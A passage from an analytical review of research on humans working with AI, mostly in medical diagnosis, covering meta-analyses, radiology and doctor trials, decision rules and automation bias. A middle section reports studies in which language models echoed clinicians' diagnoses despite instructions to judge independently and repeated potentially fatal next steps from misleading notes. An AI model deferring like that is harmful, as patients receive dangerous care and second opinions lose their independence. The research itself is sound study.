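Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, since someone who scores 55 percent on two-option questions, where guessing would score 50, has little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to overrule. But they did not test this explanation, and the results could also be due to who made the final decision. In nearly all of these systems that was a person, even when the AI was better at the task. The experiments therefore can't show how the same pairs would have done if the AI, or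 a formula, had made the final decision with the person's answer as an input.

The tasks also limit what the averages mean. In about 85 percent of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed list of options. Someone reading a hotel review or looking at a bird sees only what the AI sees, so these tasks give people little chance to use private information, as a nurse at the bedside could. In the roughly 10 percent of comparisons where people created something, such as text or an image, the pair did slightly better than the better partner alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Many experiments also scored only average accuracy, so a person who prevented one disastrous error but caused two trivial ones would count as doing harm. Nearly 98 percent of the variation between results came from real differences between the comparisons rather than from sampling error, so the average is a poor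 guide to what will happen in any particular workplace.

The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Typically, people made 30 judgments in a single session, without practice or feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the person and the AI together did on average 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse in the other conditions, but neither figure was reliably different from zero. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

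In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published a new analysis, limited to generative AI and based on almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. That loss is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because those studies may have had other advantages.

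### Doctors with a chatbot

In medicine, the dispute began with a small trial from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

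The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92 percent.

The doctors never saw the answers that scored 92 percent. The researchers got those answers with instructions they had refined over several attempts, while the doctors had to think of their own questions. Nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used such a chatbot at most once before. The trial therefore shows that giving doctors a chatbot is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a finished AI diagnosis.

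The scoring may also have favored the model. Doctors had to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The final diagnosis was worth at most 2 points. A doctor who recognized the illness at once but wrote little would have lost points that GPT-4 could earn by writing at length. The result for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through the six cases, and its estimated lead of 16 percentage points over the doctors who worked without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30.

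### Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues avoids the first of these problems, because the 227 radiologists received the AI's prediction for each chest X-ray as a probability. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them when measured against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

Seeing the prediction moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, because gains and losses canceled out. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the condition, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. It also made radiologists less accurate when, on their own, they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

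Extra information cannot, on average, hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been using it badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe their reasoning with a formula:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log odds before

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the amount by which its prediction should change the log odds. For someone who reasons perfectly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what she has not already learned from the X-ray herself. The radiologists' answers fitted best with *b* at 0.26, *d* at 0.88 and no allowance for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. They gave the AI about a quarter of the proper weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

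Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition and that a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the risk to 30 percent. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30 percent. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 30 percent. Its report gives her no new information, so her estimate should stay at 30 percent. If she treats the report as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she will arrive at 62 percent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she arrives at about 40 percent, because underweighting the AI limits the error from double-counting.

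Underweighting may be common. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found it in a separate experiment on AI recommendations, and the estimate of 0.26 is close to the trust that Kong and colleagues attributed to online workers in their model of trust and overlap. Underweighting is not universal, though, since about 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI's help.

How often people overrule an AI can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported at first and 12 percent by the second year, though some still rejected about half and others almost none. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled,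 and patient mortality did not change. The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. A radiologist had the final word throughout, so the data can't show how the AI would have done alone.

### The case for taking doctors out of the loop

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already match or beat doctors at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose skill. They write that once AI alone is consistently better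 than doctors alone, having people correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

Two of the four have money at stake. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Their financial interest is a reason to check the evidence closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

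There is strong evidence that AI can outperform doctors on written cases. In one study that the essay cites, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. In a less even comparison, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 hard cases, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one cited trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from doctors. However, the trial did not test AI under a doctor's supervision.

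The claim about supervision needs separate evidence, and the essay relies on the 2024 meta-analysis, a review of clinical studies and the history of chess. At least 20 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis concerned medicine, but most did not. The clinical review, by Liu and colleagues in 2025, pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Qian's summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics quotes the review as saying that such teams did not outperform AI alone. This does not show that adding a clinician makes the results worse. If the team and the AI alone are equally accurate, the clinician's time is wasted but no patient is worse off.

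Newer studies also leave the size and direction of the effect open. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using language models did not always beat the AI alone, and they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI and the AI alone did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the estimate was so imprecise that the doctors' odds of being right could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times those of the AI.

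The essay's precedent is chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best human-AI teams by 2017. But the human and the AI in a chess team both see the whole board, so the human has no private information. A doctor, however, may know something about the patient that nobody has entered into the AI system. How often people have such information varies by task, and a doctor has less to add when the patient describes her symptoms directly to an AI.

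### What the critics answered

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has its own interest in the matter, replied through its chief executive, John Whyte. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. These objections are about what medicine includes and what patients want, not about whether a doctor's final say might make diagnoses less accurate.

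The physician Sumant Ranji replies more directly in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*. He points out that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps in care, such as taking a history or following a guideline, rather than whether patients get better. In medicine, improving such steps has often failed to improve health. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

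The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's warning about narrow measures, but it is weaker evidence against autonomous AI because clinicians still made the decisions. A supporter of the JAMA essay could say that the AI's better plans did not reach patients, while a critic could say that the plans were rated better but would not have improved patients' health. Separating these explanations would require a trial that randomly assigns real patients to AI alone or to AI with a supervising doctor, and then follows their health.

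The essay concedes much of this. Its caveats include the reliance on simulated cases, the legal and payment rules that limit tests of unsupervised AI in live care, and a few recent studies in which doctors alone matched or beat AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, likewise found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Vinay Prasad, himself a physician, describes the response from physicians as fierce but considers the essay's central claim entirely possible.

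### Poor final decisions can contain good information

These studies show that people are bad at combining their own judgment with the AI's, but they may still have information the AI lacks. The radiology experiment measured both how well people combined the two judgments and whether they had such information.

Letting radiologists combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment brought no gain on average. Agarwal and colleagues also used a formula to combine the AI's predictions with estimates that radiologists had made from the X-ray and the patient's history, without seeing the AI's predictions. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and the combination had 0.88, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 15 to 12 percent. The formula has only three fitted numbers, so luck in fitting them is unlikely to explain the gain.

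Some of the gain may come from how the test was scored, because the specialists who set the standard were also radiologists and saw the history. Some of it probably comes from the history itself, which the AI did not have and which reduced radiologists' errors by about 4 percent on average. A hospital that could give a newer AI the same history might need the radiologist less.

Other kinds of diagnosis show a similar pattern. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which doctors and language models made different mistakes, and combining their answers gave the most accurate diagnoses. But combining human and AI judgments does not always improve on AI alone. In the Kickstarter study, no combination of people and AI beat the best language model, so Berger and colleagues go too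 far when they call such gains well documented whenever someone statistically combines independent judgments from people and AI. In general, a weaker forecaster helps only if its errors differ enough from those of the stronger one. As AI improves, fewer people will meet that condition.

A hospital with an AI that outperforms its radiologists therefore has at least two alternatives to giving them the final word. It can have a radiologist make an estimate without the AI and combine it with the AI's prediction using a weighted formula, or it can use the AI's predicted probability to decide which cases go to a radiologist and which the AI handles alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the cases in their experiment. Most went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction, and few went to a radiologist who had. They found that many more cases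 would go to radiologists who see the AI's prediction if radiologists could learn to combine it correctly with their own judgment.

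## Does it help to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer?

A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, starting from that answer and adjusting it too little. Her errors then resemble the AI's, so her estimate adds less to a formula that combines both estimates. Having her record her own judgment first is meant to prevent this.

Committing first might also improve her final decision, since she has her own reasoning to compare with the AI's answer. But she may defend her first answer even when the AI is right, and considering each case twice may take longer. Most experiments on the order of answers score only the final decision, so we can learn little from them about how useful the first answer would be as an input to a formula.

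### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared making a judgment before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They used the same written cases, one-hour limit and scoring as the earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 made little difference, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. It offered its own diagnoses and next steps, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticized each diagnosis.

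In one group, 27 doctors read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary reference works and search engines. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. Their first answers also served as the baseline for doctors working without AI.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
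| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the score for AI alone as 90 percent, but its results section gives 87 percent. The table uses 87 percent because it is an average, like the doctors' scores. The 90 percent probably comes from the median, which was 89.5.

Both groups did significantly better with AI than doctors did without it. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about 2 points in favor of answering first to 8 points in favor of seeing the AI's analysis first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't show that the order is unimportant.

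Seeing the AI's analysis first had a clearer advantage for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the paper calls clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. These decisions account for only 4 of the 19 points available, so the advantage is about a third of a point per case, but they affect a patient's care more than the rest of the answer does.

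Doctors took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, and cases took more than ten minutes on average. That difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, it grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

### The AI can copy the doctor

The AI had seen the answers of the doctors who answered first, so they did not get an independent second opinion. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 cases when it had seen them, and in only one when it had not. The system had been instructed to disregard the doctor's input.

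The trial therefore compared doctors who had seen the AI's answer with an AI that had seen the doctors' answers. It had no group in which the doctors and the AI each worked alone before comparing their conclusions, so it is not a clean test of the human-first workflow.

Copying is a problem because it makes agreement more common but a weaker reason for confidence. Suppose a doctor answers about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers about 80 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They agree 62 percent of the time, and when they agree, they are right 90 percent of the time. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer in a random half of the cases, they agree 81 percent of the time, but their shared answer is right only 78 percent of the time.

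Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 21 configurations of eight language models. Some configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They tested the models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analyzed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps. The second time, it was told to do its own analysis.

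When given an expert's notes, the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 94 percent of runs, up from 66 percent. For next steps, the share rose from 20 to 54 percent. The models also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20 percentage points on average, but the expert's notes always contained it, so a model could improve just by copying.

The researchers also wrote misleading notes that left out the correct diagnosis. These notes lowered the models' chance of listing it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o, an older model, lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

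Some of the misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11 percent. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average repetition rate across models from 32 to 5 percent. The researchers also tried telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, which recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes.

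These safeguards reduce copying, but they don't make the AI's answer independent of the doctor's. The hospital can easily protect the independence of both answers by running the AI on the facts of the case, storing its answer, and revealing it only after the doctor has recorded hers. The AI should still receive the doctor's observations, such as a rash or a painful abdomen, but not her conclusion. Withholding the observations would make it less accurate. In practice, observations and conclusions may be hard to separate, since a patient's notes often contain earlier doctors' opinions.

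### Do people revise their first answers?

People who commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may hardly use that answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 percent.

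| Measure | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions, which was about 5 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI. Those who saw the predictions at once were more influenced by them. They reported 20 percent of the findings just below the AI's threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, compared with 25 and 40 percent for the radiologists who answered first. This anchoring occurred mostly for findings that were not dangerous to the animal.

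Anchoring did little harm overall because the AI was correct on 94 percent of the findings, more often than either group. In the table, radiologists who saw its predictions at once did 2 points better than those who answered first when the AI was right, and 4 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, answering first would give better final decisions only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. This is a rough estimate because there were so few radiologists, but it shows why a workflow that protects people from a poor AI can make their decisions worse with a good one.

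Answering first did not take longer. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, but those who answered first rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work. They had to reopen a diagnosis they considered finished, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this interruption made them more likely to disregard the AI.

An experiment with untrained people found the same trade-off. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some workers saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think.

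When the AI was wrong, workers in the three forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the advice immediately and 49 percent for those without AI. Across all questions, however, the forcing designs did no better than showing the advice immediately (57 percent compared with 56), so workers in them must have made slightly less use of the AI's correct advice. The main results pool the three designs, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. People also tended to do worst on the AI's errors in the designs they liked and trusted most, so a safer workflow could be unpopular.

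People sometimes change their first answers. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on 82 cases of rare hormonal and metabolic disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed it with an AI's analysis ("serial collaboration"). Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's analysis from the start ("concurrent collaboration"). The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 57 percent of the cases. Working alone, junior specialists were right in 35 percent and residents in 23 percent.

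Final accuracy was similar in the two arms, at 48 to 56 percent for the doctors who answered first and 45 to 62 percent for those in the concurrent arm. But the doctors who answered first ended up closer to the AI. The correlation between their correctness and the AI's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent arm. After seeing the AI's analysis, the doctors who answered first corrected 35 to 47 percent of their wrong diagnoses.

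These doctors were much less accurate than the AI on diseases they had rarely seen, so they had good reason to change their minds. The veterinary radiologists were doing familiar work and were nearly as accurate as their AI. This may explain the different results, though the two arms of the study by Huang and colleagues also had different participants, only 11 in all. Recording a judgment first does not make the final one independent, so a hospital that wants independent information has to keep the first answer, even if the doctor later changes it.

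### Combining answers by a fixed rule

If first answers contain the independent information, a rule can combine them without anyone having to weigh the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule of this kind in *Beyond AI advice*, one that needs no past data. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them.

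The researchers simulated this rule with ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice before deciding. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34 percent of the time, while the second person independently chose the AI's answer 71 percent of the time. The rule did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People kept their correct answers 80 percent of the time after seeing the AI's advice, but the second person agreed with them only 47 percent of the time. The rule did better overall because the AI was right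 in 77 percent of cases.

It also took more labor, because the second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. The study did not test whether a second person who could see the AI's advice would have worked equally well, given the same extra time. The second person helps most when highly skilled, so a hospital could have junior doctors read every case and call on a senior doctor only for disagreements.

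The rule amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated, then

accuracy of the rule = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the rule is right about 83 percent of the time. It beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy, *a*, is below *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), where *h* is each person's accuracy. That limit is about 84 percent in this example, and 69 percent if people are right only 60 percent of the time. The rule is a poor choice when the AI is much better than the people, because two people can always outvote it.

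People who work alone can also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5 percent of the time, but would have been right 75.6 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. When AI assisted participants during the task, their remaining errors were more varied, and groups gained more from voting. Seeing an AI's output therefore doesn't always make people's errors more alike.

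Breast cancer screening is well suited to separate readings because in many programs two radiologists already examine every mammogram. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two readers and gave its own reading instead of advising a radiologist.

Diagnoses from a patient's full history are harder to combine by vote because there are thousands of possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, describe the method behind the Max Planck Institute's finding that doctors and language models do best together. A program first matches different names for the same disease. Each doctor or model has a weight based on accuracy on other cases, and each diagnosis they list scores that weight divided by its rank on the list.

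Suppose the AI has a weight of 0.6 and the doctor 0.4. The AI lists pneumonia first and a lung clot second, while the doctor lists only a lung clot. Pneumonia scores 0.6, and the clot scores 0.6/2 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the clot moves to the top. The doctor can change the result despite her lower weight because the AI also listed her diagnosis.

The researchers applied the method to 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors. Adding one doctor improved the results of every language model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time. When both were wrong, they seldom put the same diagnosis first, so agreement was strong evidence that a diagnosis was correct.

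The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others of that generation. The best model gained least from a doctor's help, so today's much stronger models would probably gain less. Zöller and colleagues warn that the cases may leave out many common, straightforward problems, which would make the benefit look larger than it would be in practice.

### What to ask the person for

A whole forecast may be the wrong thing to ask a person for. When a sales planner forecasts next month's demand, much of her effort goes into analyzing past sales, which the algorithm already handles more consistently. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking instead for the "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of facts the algorithm doesn't use.

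Suppose an algorithm makes the best possible use of past sales, but events known only to the planner typically move demand up or down by 10 units. If she gives a whole forecast, she makes a random error of about 20 units in interpreting past sales and another of about 5 in judging the events. If she only adjusts the algorithm's forecast for the events, she makes just the second error. Combining her answer with the algorithm's forecast, using the best weight for each case, would reduce the typical error from 10 units to 9 with her whole forecast and to 4.5 with her adjustment. The whole forecast helps less because her errors in interpreting past sales obscure what she knows about the events.

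Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage is larger when people make more random errors in using the shared data, and smaller when they make more in using private facts. Someone who made no random errors would do equally well with either question.

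The planner can answer this question before seeing the algorithm's forecast, but she needs to know which facts the algorithm uses. Otherwise she may raise the forecast to account for a promotion that it already includes. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, lists this kind of double counting among the causes of harmful adjustments.

People who see an algorithm's forecast tend to adjust it even when they have no information the algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants who predicted demand for 20 products tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they had such information. They stayed too close to the algorithm's forecast when they had useful facts and moved too far from it when they had none, which increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent. Showing them which facts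 the algorithm used reduced errors by 25 percent, and steering them to adjust its forecast only for information it lacked reduced errors by 34 percent.

Asking people how much to adjust the AI's prediction for facts it lacks suits a planner who has heard about a factory closure better than a radiologist who reads the same image as the AI. The radiologist may contribute by interpreting the image differently, which the question would not capture. The question could also miss a nurse's conviction that something is wrong if she cannot name a fact behind it. In such cases, a hospital could first ask for an overall probability, and then for any facts missing from the record and how much they should change the AI's prediction.

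## Can people catch the cases in which a model fails?

Organizations that ask a person to check a model's answers often don't expect her to predict better in ordinary cases. They expect her to notice when the model has gone wrong, which can happen in at least four ways:

- The input data are wrong, for example because a database returns a zero for a family with a long record.
- The population has changed, so patterns in the old data no longer hold.
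- A rare fact decides the case and the model doesn't use it, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.
- The tool's owner has altered it, so its recommendations change although the cases have not.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly. A reviewer checks them all and overturns 60 percent of the model's errors and 10 percent of its correct answers. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors but makes 95 correct answers wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 950 to 885. She lowers the model's accuracy even though she catches most of its errors, because there are 19 times as many correct answers as errors.

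Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she overturns, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Then

change in accuracy = *c*(1 − *a*) − *f*·*a*

With *a* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.6, the change is positive only if *f* is below about 3.2 percent, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct answer. Even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy if she overturned more than 5.3 percent of the correct answers.

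The next table shows how the same reviewer, with *c* at 60 percent and *f* at 10 percent, would affect the results of models of different accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Errors repaired per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled | Net change | Break-even rate of wrongful overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 99 | −93 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | −65 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | +40 | 15% |
| 60% | 240 | 60 | +180 | 40% |

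She begins to help when the model's accuracy falls below about 86 percent. An organization might therefore keep her in case the model breaks down, but at these rates she makes the results worse while it works normally. If the model is right 95 percent of the time normally and 60 percent when it breaks, she improves the overall result only if it is broken for more than about 27 percent of cases.

A rise in her overrides could still warn a manager that the model is broken. She overturns 125 of every 1,000 answers when the model is working and 300 when it is broken, and the manager can count overrides long before the outcomes are known. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) proposes testing override rates as a safety indicator.

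The calculation also changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose each of the 30 repairs finds a cancer that the model missed, and each of the 95 spoiled answers leads to a needless scan. The reviewer does more good than harm if a missed cancer is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless scan. If instead her repairs prevented needless scans and her mistakes missed cancers, she could do more harm than good even if she wrongly overturned very few of the model's answers.

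### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how people respond to wrong scores in real decisions. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from county records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

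The county later discovered that its database had been returning false zeros for some inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated from correct data. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers investigated many of the reports whose scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. When a correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with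 underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They declined 43 percent of the reports marked mandatory by mistake, only modestly more than the 34 percent they declined among all reports marked mandatory. Below the highest range of scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount overestimates.

The workers could correct a case without realizing that its score was wrong, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

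This is good evidence that a person with separate access to the facts can limit the damage from wrong input data. It is weaker evidence that she would improve on a model working properly. The study mostly judged workers against the model's recalculated score, which is also a prediction and can be wrong about a child.

According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2022 study of the same agency by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

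Cheng's team compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while the experiment compared workers with and without a tool, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They could both hold if people and algorithms are biased in different ways. Neither result alone shows that the decisions became more accurate.

### How wrong advice misleads people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

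Sánchez describes an experiment on errors of commission in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table shows the break-even formula applied to the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Radiologist improves on the AI if its accuracy is below |
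|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The least experienced radiologists corrected 19.8 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions but replaced 20.3 percent of its right ones with wrong answers, so their changes would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. The most experienced radiologists did much better but still missed more than half of the errors. These figures may not apply to clinical practice, because real systems make far fewer mistakes than this simulated one and no patient's care depended on the answers.

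A smaller experiment tested whether people catch cancers that an AI misses. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors, but the same readers examined the cases both ways, so the drop is hard to explain by differences in skill.

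Training people to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and they could choose whether to consult a language model on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice.

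Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether training reduced the damage. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

People may not know when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so rating it as influential was no sign that it had helped. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

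### Failures that show only in the totals

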